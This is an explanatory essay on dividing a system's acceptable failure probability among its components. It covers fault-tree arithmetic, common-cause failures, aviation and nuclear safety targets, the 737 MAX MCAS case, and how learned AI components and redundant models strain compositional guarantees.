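# Risk budgets for AI systems: dividing an acceptable failure probability among components, and when component guarantees add up

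## What a risk budget is, and what a guarantee needs in order to compose

A risk budget is a limit on a whole system's risk, divided among the system's parts. Aircraft certifiers and nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades, fund managers use the same term for a related practice, and some researchers now want to apply it to AI. The limit for the whole system, called the system-level target, is the highest failure probability that the people responsible will accept. Each part's share is its component budget, and dividing the target into these shares is called allocation.

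Risk budgets are appealing because a car maker can't test every combination of camera, planning software and brakes, which different suppliers often build. If each supplier shows that its part stays within its share of the risk, and the shares add up to no more than the target, then nobody has to test the whole car to the same standard. This reasoning relies on a compositional guarantee, which is a bound on system failure that follows from bounds on the components and a stated rule for combining them. Such a guarantee holds only under conditions that are easy to leave unchecked.

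### Units, exposure and severity

A failure probability needs a unit. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the two that engineers use for protective equipment. One is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that a device can't do its job at the moment someone needs it:

$$PFD_{avg} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} PFD(t)\,dt$$

Here $\tau$ is the interval between regular tests. An idle shut-off valve may break unnoticed, so the chance of failure rises until the next test, and the formula gives the average over the interval. The other measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. According to NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the safety standard for process plants recommends the per-demand figure where demands are rare and the per-hour figure where the equipment works continuously.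 It permits either for cases in between.

Converting a failure probability per demand into a failure rate per year requires knowing how often demands occur. A brake that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands fails about once in 10,000 years if it is needed once a year, and about once in a century if it is needed a hundred times a year. For a robot on an errand or a program that completes a job, the natural unit is the mission or task.

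Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, weight the risk budget for each condition by exposure, which is how often the system meets that condition in use. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system whose camera can fail because of glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. Each condition $i$ has an estimated exposure weight $\omega_i$ and a budget $\delta_i$ for the failure probability in that condition. The sum $\sum_i \omega_i\delta_i$ must not exceed the total $\delta$. Scratched lenses are rare, so their budget per encounter can be generous. The sum covers the camera's whole risk only if the list includes every condition it meets, because an unlisted condition, such as snow, has no weight or budget.

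Severity is the size of the harm from a failure. A single failure probability does not distinguish a dented bumper from a dead pedestrian, so engineers usually set a separate target for each class of harm, with the lowest probability for the worst class. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, one in a billion operating hours, and stress that no engineering calculation yields such a number. They compare it to a speed limit, where society tolerates the accidents that still happen at that speed because it also wants to get around.

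### Three components in series

A delivery robot might have a target of 1 failure in 10,000 missions. It has three components: perception, planning and actuation (the motors and brakes). They are in series, meaning the mission fails if any one of them fails. The designer allocates 5 failures in 100,000 missions to perception, 3 to planning and 2 to actuation, which add up to the target of 10 in 100,000.

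Adding is legitimate because of the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. The reason is plain in the rule for two events that Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, give in their manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

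The plain sum counts the missions on which both components fail twice. Dropping the subtraction can only overstate the risk.

The bound overstates the failure probability very little if the robot's components fail independently, since the true figure is then 9.9997 in 100,000. If their failures never coincide, the figure is exactly 10. If planning and actuation fail only on missions where perception has failed too, it drops to 5. No pattern of dependence can push it above 10, so the designer doesn't have to know the pattern. The bound also holds for any other split with the same total, such as 8, 1 and 1. The designer chooses among splits based on cost and feasibility, and in this robot perception gets half the budget because it is the hardest part to make reliable.

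Larger systems call for a diagram such as a fault tree, a method that Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The tree starts from one unwanted outcome (the top event) and works down through its immediate causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The robot's tree is a single OR gate with three branches. At an OR gate the analyst adds the probabilities. Vesely and colleagues put the error from this at about ten percent when each probability is below 0.1, always on the cautious side. At an AND gate the analyst multiplies the probabilities, which can give the wrong answer if the causes are not independent.

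### Adding a backup

Suppose no supplier can build a perception module that fails on only 5 in 100,000 missions, but two suppliers each sell one that fails on 7 in 1,000. The designer installs both, so that perception fails only if both modules fail. This is redundant failure, shown in the tree as an AND gate beneath the perception branch. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.007 × 0.007, or 4.9 in 100,000, which is just within perception's share of the risk budget. On paper, the pair meets a target that a single module could meet only by failing 140 times less often than either of them.

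The product is right only if a failure of the first module leaves the second module's chances unchanged. Vesely and colleagues give the general rule, in which $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of B once A has happened:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Now suppose that fog causes many of the failures of both modules, and that the second fails on one in ten of the missions on which the first fails. Both then fail on 7 in 10,000 missions, which is fourteen times perception's share and seven times the target for the whole robot, even though neither module's own failure rate has changed.

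A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail together because of one shared cause. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives an example with three redundant parts, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If the parts fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures come from a cause that the three parts share, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the probability rises to 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Even if the shared cause accounts for only 0.1% of failures, the probability is 1,000 times higher than if the parts failed independently. Analysts account for this by adding a separate branch to the fault tree for the common cause, joined to the redundant group by an OR gate. For redundant parts of the same kind, that branch often contributes more to the group's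 failure probability than everything else combined.

### Dependence helps in series and hurts in parallel

The same correlation that makes a backup less useful makes a series system slightly safer. In a numerical illustration, Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, takes two components that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.298 between their failures. For two components with the same failure probability $p$, the chance that both fail is

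$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.05^2 + 0.298 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0167$$

The chance that either fails is then 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0167. The table compares these figures with those for independence and the extreme case.

| How the two components fail | Either fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| With correlation 0.298 | 8.33% | 1.67% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

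When one failure is enough to spoil a mission, failures that cluster on the same hard cases spoil fewer missions than independent failures would. But when one component is supposed to back up the other, clustering makes the chance of losing both 6.7 times what it would be if they failed independently. Li took the correlation from a real two-stage pipeline but did not build a redundant version of it, so the right-hand column is calculated rather than measured.

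In a series system with two components, a designer can account exactly for correlation by subtracting the pairwise overlap from the sum of the shares. With three components, subtracting every pairwise overlap can give a badly wrong estimate. If three components always fail together, each with probability $p$, the sum is $3p$ and the three overlaps also total $3p$, so the estimate is zero while the system fails with probability $p$. Better data on pairs cannot fix this. Li constructs two cases in which three components each fail half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. The chance that at least one component fails is 73% in one case and 96% in the other. Independence would give 87.5%, so a series system can fail more often than it would under independence even when every pair is positively correlated.

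The union bound can be safely tightened by subtracting overlaps only for a set of pairs that links all the components without forming a loop. For three components, that means two pairs. Estimating those overlaps requires joint records of failures, whereas the plain union bound requires no knowledge of dependence.

### Conditions for adding guarantees

The union bound lets us add component bounds, but the sum bounds the system's risk only if six conditions hold. Each is listed below with a way the robot could violate it.

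1. Every bound names its operational domain, the range and frequency of conditions for which the failure probability holds. *The perception team measured its rate in dry weather, and the robot works in Bergen.*
2. The combination rule is valid under the dependence actually present. *The designer multiplies the failure rates of two cameras that share a power supply.*
3. Each component's output stays within what the next component's bound takes for granted. *Perception reports every pedestrian, but a metre from where they stand, and the planner's bound covers errors of up to half a metre.*
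4. Hazards that arise from interaction have a share of the budget. *The steering and braking controllers both meet their specifications, and together they tip the robot over.*
5. The statistical confidence behind the bounds is combined as well. *Three teams each report 95% confidence, and the safety case claims 95% for the whole.*
6. The bounds are renewed after changes. *Engineers retrain the perception network and keep last year's certificate.*

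Engineers meet the condition on outputs with an assume-guarantee contract, which states that a component has a given property provided its inputs meet given conditions. If the perception component guarantees positions to within half a metre, and the planner's guarantee assumes that accuracy, then the planner's guarantee applies to the perception component's output.

A combination rule sharper than plain addition can be hard to prove. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI systems, has separate results for errors from adapting a language model and errors from grounding its answers. It combines them by addition and leaves open a full theorem on how the two kinds of error compose. It also gives a stronger result that holds if the two kinds of error are independent, but its trial of a five-layer compliance assistant suggests that they are dependent.

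Interaction between components is the risk most likely to have nobody responsible for it, because each supplier answers for one component. Vesely and colleagues insist throughout their handbook that a system is "not simply equal to the sum of its parts". *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical framework for monitoring AI risk over time, gives each of three components a ceiling on its risk. It divides the permitted chance $\delta$ of breaching any ceiling evenly over the components and over $T$ time steps, so that each gets $\delta/3T$ per step. With a total of 3% over 100 steps, each share is 1 in 10,000. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system's risk then stays below the sum of the ceilings plus a term for interaction. Including that term is good practice, but the result assumes that the interaction error is bounded, and somebody has to find the bound by studying the whole system, which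 is the work that the budget was supposed to save.

The union bound also applies to confidence. A procedure that gives bounds at 95% confidence produces a wrong bound at most 5% of the time. With three such bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15%, so all three hold jointly with at least 85% confidence. For the set to hold with 95% confidence, each team must work at about 98.3%, which takes more evidence. To show that actuation fails on at most 2 in 100,000 missions, a team needs about 150,000 missions without a single failure at 95% confidence, and about 205,000 at 98.3%. Stricter targets require far larger samples. Levy and Perl want to certify one failure in a billion at 99% confidence, and they point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, for the sample size. That inequality gives a sample of roughly two billion billion, even if no failure occurs.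 A bound based only on counting failure-free trials would still need 4.6 billion of them.

Li also warns that some statistical guarantees hold only on average over all the calibration samples a team might have drawn. Component guarantees of this kind add up to a guarantee about the system's average failure rate over those samples, but they don't bound the failure rate of the one system the team calibrated and shipped.

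In their handbook, Vesely and colleagues treat a redesigned system as a new system that needs its own analysis. In their more recent proposal, Levy and Perl similarly require a new certificate after any material update or whenever the operational domain changes.

### Why learned components strain these conditions

A learned component is a part, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data and which has no complete written specification. Fault-tree arithmetic was developed around valves, pumps and relays. Vesely and colleagues define probability as the share of trials with a given outcome as the number of trials grows without limit. This definition suits valves because identical valves wear out at different, unpredictable times. But a network with fixed weights and no random sampling returns the same answer every time it is given the same image, so it either always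 fails on that image or never does. Its errors are systematic, and its "failure probability" measures how often it encounters images it gets wrong.

In a variant of the robot example, a single learned perception module fails on 1 in 1,000 night missions and 1 in a million day missions. If 4% of missions are at night, it fails on about 4.1 in 100,000 missions overall, which is within its share of 5 in 100,000. If the company takes on winter deliveries and 30% of missions are at night, the same network fails on about 30 in 100,000 missions, which is three times the target for the whole robot.

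Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a component receives in use and those on which it was trained or tested. It can destroy a guarantee while ordinary performance still looks tolerable. Li tested language models that classify network traffic and output a set of candidate labels, with a statistical guarantee that the set usually contains the right one. When Li moved the models to traffic from a different dataset, the sets missed the right label 100% of the time in all 12 combinations tested, even where the model's single best guess was right in up to 78% of cases. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the failure.

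Redundancy also gives less protection when components fail together. NASA warns analysts never to enter one failure in a fault tree under two names, because an AND gate will then treat a single failure as a double one. Giving two networks separate boxes in the tree comes close to that mistake if they learned from similar data and both go wrong on a cyclist carrying a ladder, since the two failures are practically one event. How often language models and independently written programs fail together has to be measured.

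NASA advises analysts to extend the tree only as far as failure data exist for the system's parts. For a neural network, the tree stops at the network itself, because individual weights have no failure rates of their own. Levy and Perl instead divide the inputs into glare, scratches and noise, which is sensible but leaves the list open-ended. They also confine the method to natural disturbances. An attacker who can choose the inputs makes the exposure weights meaningless as measures of how often each condition occurs, because the attacker can present the camera with the rarest condition every time.

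Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects inputs outside the certified domain during operation and brings the vehicle to a safe stop. This seems the right kind of measure, but the monitor can also fail, so it needs a share of the budget. If it is a learned component, someone has to establish its failure rate on inputs that nobody foresaw.

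## Airliners and nuclear plants: fixing the total and dividing it

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which Levy and Perl borrow from aviation, goes back to Concorde. British regulators derived it from three rough estimates, and airliners still have to meet it. The US Federal Aviation Administration recounts the derivation in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for manufacturers.

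### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators started from the accident record, which showed about one severe accident, from all causes, per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems, such as the flight controls, hydraulics and electrical supply, caused about a tenth of these accidents, and they wanted a new design to do no worse. All of Concorde's systems together could therefore cause at most one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

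That was the system-level target, and checking it directly would have been a huge job. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a body of European regulators, later explained the difficulty in *AMJ 25.1309*: nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the target until engineers have analysed all its systems numerically and together. The British got round this by assuming that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever faults bring it about. Each one received an equal share of the total:

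$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The European regulators admitted that they had chosen the figure of 100 arbitrarily. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, still teaches the same derivation as the background to Europe's current rules.

As with the delivery robot, the union bound justifies adding the shares, because any one of the conditions is enough to destroy the aircraft. But the sum stays within 1 in 10 million only if there are no more conditions than assumed. If an airliner had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at its limit, the sum would be three times the original total. The FAA sets a limit for each condition but none for their sum, so a manufacturer could comply fully and exceed the total without anyone noticing.

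The limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours is less strict than it looks, because it applies to each failure condition separately. Most fleets will never fly a billion hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million. In that time, one condition at its limit has about a 6% chance of occurring, but a hundred such conditions would cause about six disasters. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them, and with several rules that involve no probabilities, have proved acceptably safe in service.

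This record is a better argument for the number than the derivation is. But it supports the whole package of rules, so it gives little support for using the number alone in another technology. Even so, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's regulator planned to apply one in a billion to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. The factor of 100 used to derive that number came from an assumption about large aircraft.

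In setting the figure, regulators and their engineers chose to accept roughly the level of safety of aircraft already flying in the 1960s. The FAA adopted the values in *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) because aircraft had become so complex that engineers could no longer judge the effects of some failures from conventional analysis, tests and past experience. This advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply and is not binding. The regulation itself requires only that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable".

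### Severity classes and the single-failure rule

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes of severity, and the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 from each class to the next. The table's last column gives the corresponding level of rigour for software, which works differently from the probability limits.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
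| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

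These limits are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA may accept a calculated result up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one, because component failure data are seldom precise enough to justify a stricter test. If each of a hundred catastrophic conditions used the full tolerance, the total would be three times the original target.

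The manufacturer must show both that a catastrophic condition is sufficiently improbable and that no single failure can cause it, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Under this definition, the failure of both of the delivery robot's perception modules would count as a single failure until the designer had shown that no shared cause, such as fog, could make both fail.

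The FAA also restricts averaging a failure's probability over flight time. If a failure is dangerous only during landing, spreading its probability over a ten-hour flight would make it look ten times smaller, so the manufacturer has to meet the limit per flight instead.

Some calculations need the probability that an aircraft meets a particular outside condition, and the FAA publishes values for these that analysts may use without further proof. The values can be unreliable. Earlier observation put the probability of flight conditions that lead to a stall at 1 in 100,000 flights, while a later study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre gives 5 in 100 million, 200 times lower. For some hazards, the FAA no longer uses probabilities. It could not define realistic scenarios for the failure of evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests.

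### Following one target down to a part

Manufacturers usually allocate the acceptable failure probability using two documents from the standards body SAE International. ARP4754B describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A describes how to assess their safety. A simplified example is the thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing.

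Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the aircraft has to do and how each function could go wrong. For example, the aircraft has to slow down on the runway, and a thrust reverser that helps it do so could open in flight. The engineers class this as catastrophic, so it must happen less than once per billion flight hours, whatever parts the reverser system ends up containing.

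Next comes a preliminary assessment of the proposed system. Suppose it has an electronic control unit and a mechanical lock. The reverser opens in flight only if the control unit sends a false command and the lock has already failed, so the fault tree has an AND gate. The lock can fail without anyone noticing, because nothing happens until somebody needs it. For a pair of this kind, the FAA gives a split in which the active part fails at most once in a million hours and the hidden fault is present at most 1 time in 1,000:

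$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$$

These shares become requirements for the people who build and maintain the parts. If the lock fails once in 100,000 hours, mechanics have to check it every 100 hours, since the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks must not exceed 1 in 1,000. If the supplier can only reduce the control unit's false commands to one in 100,000 hours, the hidden fault must be ten times rarer, and mechanics have to check the lock every 10 hours, so the manufacturer would probably prefer a better control unit.

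Once the parts exist, the engineers put measured failure rates into the fault tree, assess each finished system, and then assess all the systems together for the whole aircraft. They also look for anything that would make it wrong to multiply the failure probabilities. A zonal analysis covers equipment installed close together, a particular-risk analysis covers outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and a common-mode analysis covers shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance.

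A design can meet the limit on total risk and still break other safety rules. The FAA gives an example of a fault tree with seven combinations of failures, for an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. But three of the combinations break other rules. One relies on a part whose hidden fault is present 4 times in 1,000, above the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. The other two share a hidden fault that, once present, leaves the aircraft exposed to active failures that happen too often. From the time the hidden fault occurs until the next inspection, one more failure would cause a crash, and an average over the whole fleet doesn't show this.

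### Why software gets a level of rigour

The arithmetic so far concerns parts that break. The FAA distinguishes a failure, which stops a part from working as intended, from an error, which is a mistake such as a wrong requirement or a bug. Software errors, like those of a neural network, are systematic, so they have no breakage rate to enter in the fault tree.

Showing that real flights produce inputs that trigger a fatal bug less than once per billion hours would take billions of failure-free hours. A thousand computers running day and night would need about 340 years to show this with even 95% confidence, and the test would have to start over after the first bug fix.

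Regulators therefore ask for development assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors, with more of it where the consequences are worse. For aircraft software, the FAA accepts DO-178C, a standard from the US standards body RTCA. Level A applies where a malfunction could be catastrophic and sets 71 objectives, covering work such as reviews, tests and record-keeping. Level B sets 69, Level C 62, Level D 26 and Level E none. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change its outcome.

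None of this yields a probability, and the standard warns engineers not to treat a level as a failure rate. To show that a brake controller meets its limit, an engineer adds up the failure rates of its chips and connectors. For the code, the engineer shows that the developers worked to the right level. The risk budget therefore has a numerical total for hardware but no number for software, even though a failure in either can crash the aircraft. The method assumes that enough rigour makes the software's failure probability small. Service experience is encouraging, but it comes from software written to detailed requirements by people working under the same rules.

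Manufacturers can, in a loose sense, divide the levels among parts. When two independently developed items would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, SAE's guidelines allow the manufacturer to develop both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C. This resembles an AND gate, but no theorem shows that two Level B items are equivalent to one Level A item. Whether they are depends on how often separately written programs fail together, which researchers have measured.

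Developers usually assure software under DO-178C by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can't do this for a trained neural network, because nobody writes the code it uses to recognise a runway sign, and its weights don't correspond to requirements. Engineers who want to certify one have gone back to deriving a numerical budget, as in the airport sign example.

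### The nuclear route starts from deaths

American nuclear regulators based their total on the risks of death that people living near a plant already face. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to draw up an action plan. One item, *Task V.A*, called on the Commission to explain its approach to acceptable risk and, as far as possible, to set numerical safety goals.

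The question was openly political. At a workshop, the NRC asked participants what degree of safety was mandatory or desirable, and what economic and social consequences of a goal would be acceptable. It issued a policy in 1983, evaluated it, and approved the final version in June 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported the policy's underlying principle that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants.

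The NRC expresses this principle in two numerical objectives:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

For the first objective, "near" a plant means within a mile of the site boundary (Kadak, 2008, *Safety Goals*). If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, this objective allows a neighbour an extra annual risk of 5 in 10 million. If about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer each year, the second objective allows an extra annual risk of 2 in a million.

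An engineer designing a cooling pump can't do much with these figures, because the chance that a neighbour dies depends on the wind, the evacuation and the local population as well as on the reactor. The NRC therefore uses subsidiary targets for events at the plant itself. Damage to the reactor core should happen at most once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release, meaning a big escape of radioactivity before people nearby can get away, at most once in 100,000 years.

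Meeting the subsidiary targets protects neighbours enough to satisfy the health objectives only if each accident is unlikely enough to kill them. At one large early release per 100,000 years, a plant meets the first objective if each release gives the average neighbour at most a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death. At one core damage accident per 10,000 years, it meets the second if the chance of a fatal cancer after core damage is at most 1 in 50. A plant beside a town that is hard to evacuate might therefore meet the subsidiary target and still miss the health objective.

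The gap between the two subsidiary targets sets a further allocation, for the containment building and other safeguards. If a reactor uses its full allowance for core damage, these have to prevent a large early release in nine out of ten cases of core damage. Checking whether they do requires their chance of failure given that the core is already damaged. A figure measured under ordinary conditions could be far too low, because an earthquake can damage the cooling system and the containment together.

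The Commission resisted giving the engineering targets the same standing as the health goals. In 1998 its advisory committee on reactor safeguards had recommended making core damage frequency a fundamental goal, with a value of 1 in 10,000, according to the NRC's account (2000). The staff then proposed a milder, qualitative goal of preventing severe core damage. The Commission rejected this too and told the staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, so a plant that misses one is not automatically breaking the law.

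Both routes rest on a judgement that cannot be calculated. Aviation regulators judged that new aircraft should be about as safe as existing ones. The NRC judged that a thousandth of the risk people already run is too small to matter, but health statistics give no reason to choose a thousandth over a hundredth. The NRC also holds in its policy that the risk to society from nuclear power should be no greater than that from other viable ways to generate electricity.

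The nuclear approach has two advantages. Commissioners appointed by the President chose the number in public, and they acknowledged that the question was one of values. The total also refers to harm to a person, so it doesn't depend on how many failure conditions a machine has. The disadvantage is a longer chain of estimates between the goal and any part an engineer can test.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a modern risk budget failing. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor reported a high angle of attack during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

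On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere and killed 157. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing and the FAA had assessed MCAS.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and classed this hazard as major in normal flight. A major hazard is allowed to occur once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. At that rate, a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about twelve such activations a year. That is tolerable if every crew copes, and Boeing assumed that they would. It expected pilots to recognise the movement of the stabilizer, counter it at once with the ordinary controls, and follow a memorised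 procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued. According to the NTSB, these assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing tested the hazard in a flight simulator, but it produced the fault by moving the stabilizer directly. In a real failure, the cause would be upstream, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which also disrupts other instruments. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots had to diagnose several problems at once, and the warnings did not point clearly to the stabilizer. The simulator pilots received none of these warnings and had only one problem to diagnose.

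MCAS also behaved differently from an ordinary runaway. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement. But MCAS stopped after about ten seconds, then started again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in about six minutes.

The classification also affected the hardware. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have prohibited this design, no matter how reliable the sensor was. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force at the time, also advised that a single failure should not significantly reduce a crew's ability to cope. Judging whether one bad sensor would do so required the same assumption about how pilots would respond.

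If false activations occur at the limit of 1 in 100,000 hours, and crashes must stay below 1 in a billion hours, that assumption requires crews to recover from at least 9,999 of every 10,000 activations. The NTSB describes three flights on which the fault occurred. On the first, a Lion Air crew switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and landed safely. The other two flights crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, and investigators looked at them because of the crashes, but two crashes in three flights are very hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

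In March 2016, during development, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds. It had pilots evaluate the hazards again in the simulator and left the classification unchanged. Any guarantee needs to be checked again after a change, and Boeing did this, but with the same assumptions and without the other alerts.

The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind the classification. *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (AINonline, 2019) reports that the board traced part of the problem to FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on multiple alerts. One of the board's seven recommendations, Aerospace America reports, was that tests should include the effect of all possible alerts on how pilots recognise and respond to a failure.

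A second inquiry, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification process as a whole, with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents, each of which could look acceptable to its reader, and no single analysis ran from the aircraft down to the parts. The FAA's staff did not know enough about MCAS to see what it could do.

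Boeing's redesign made MCAS depend on both sensors. According to AIR101 (2019), an FAA official told Congress that the new version would not operate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would otherwise operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Faulty readings can now activate MCAS only if both sensors are wrong in a similar way. A single faulty sensor can still disable MCAS, but that is much safer than a false activation.

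### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that safety is a property of a whole system and that engineers can't work it out from the reliabilities of its components. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that a system can cause an accident while every part does exactly what its designers specified. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered the jolt as a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. In that case the legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, and engineers could not have predicted the loss by adding up their failure rates.

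Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with an accident to be avoided and the commands that control the system. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, fail to give it, give it too late or continue it too long. For MCAS, they would ask when a nose-down command is dangerous. One answer is "when the aircraft isn't close to a stall", which leads them to ask how the software determines whether it is. The method produces no probabilities, and Leveson considers this an advantage because she thinks the probabilities for software and human behaviour are mostly fictitious.

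The 737 MAX supports much of this. The MCAS software followed its specification, and the stabilizer moved when commanded. The danger came from how one faulty sensor reading affected the software, the warnings and the pilots together. Engineers could not have found this danger from a reliability figure for any one of them, and the probability limit for a major hazard gave a false impression of precision.

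The case doesn't fit her argument perfectly, though. A component did give false readings, and the arithmetic was correct but used the wrong hazard classification. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, a rule from the conventional method would have caught the reliance on one sensor.

Defenders of the conventional method reply that allocation is only one part of a safety assessment, and that the other parts exist to find interactions. The written guidance supports them. The FAA tells manufacturers to examine each function in relation to the others, and warns that individually minor or major conditions can be catastrophic in combination. It lists sensors that feed several systems among the possible sources of common-cause failure. In guidance from 2007 that appears alongside *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, Europe's regulator, EASA, noted that regulators had sometimes accepted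 designs known to encourage crew errors, expecting training or procedures to compensate, and that this was often a mistake. The same guidance advises manufacturers to evaluate the flight deck as a whole, since two functions that regulators approved separately may be incompatible when combined.

This reply correctly describes the method on paper. But accepting it means accepting Leveson's main point, because component budgets do not identify interactions. They limit how often a listed failure condition may occur, and people who study the whole aircraft have to supply the list and the severity classes. On the 737 MAX, Boeing and the FAA had procedures for that study but carried them out badly. A stricter numerical limit on sensor failures would have made the accidents rarer, but it would not have corrected the mistake about how a false reading would affect a crew.

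The FAA has since tightened its guidance. The 2024 version follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Manufacturers must verify that crews will recognise a warning and consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But the FAA still thinks it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. If reviewers judge that pilots can recognise a failure and that the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilots succeed every time.

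## Redundant software and language models: how often failures coincide

SAE's guidelines sometimes let a manufacturer develop two independent programs to Level B where a single program would need Level A. Designers use redundancy in a similar way when they back up one neural network with another or have a second language model check the first. In each case, the designer claims a lower failure probability in the risk budget for the pair than for either part. How large a reduction is justified depends on how often the second part fails when the first has failed.

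### The beta-factor model

In nuclear power and the process industries, engineers often estimate joint failures with the beta-factor model. They divide the failure probability $Q$ of each channel (one of the redundant parts) into two portions. A fraction $\beta$ comes from shared causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest strikes each channel independently. For two channels,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2$$

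If each channel fails 1 time in 1,000 and beta is 5%, the shared term is 5 in 100,000 and the other term is below 1 in a million. The pair therefore fails about 50 times as often as the 1 in a million found by multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities. The second channel makes the system about 20 times more reliable ($1/\beta$), instead of 1,000 times. A third channel would add almost nothing, because the shared causes disable it too. NASA's example of three parts with a common manufacturing flaw is the same model with a beta of 1%.

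The delivery robot's perception share is 5 failures in 100,000 missions. If beta is 5%, each of the two modules may fail on only about 1 mission in 1,000. The modules on sale fail on 7 in 1,000, so the pair would fail on about 39 in 100,000 missions, about eight times its share. To stay within the budget with those modules, the designer would need a beta below 0.015%.

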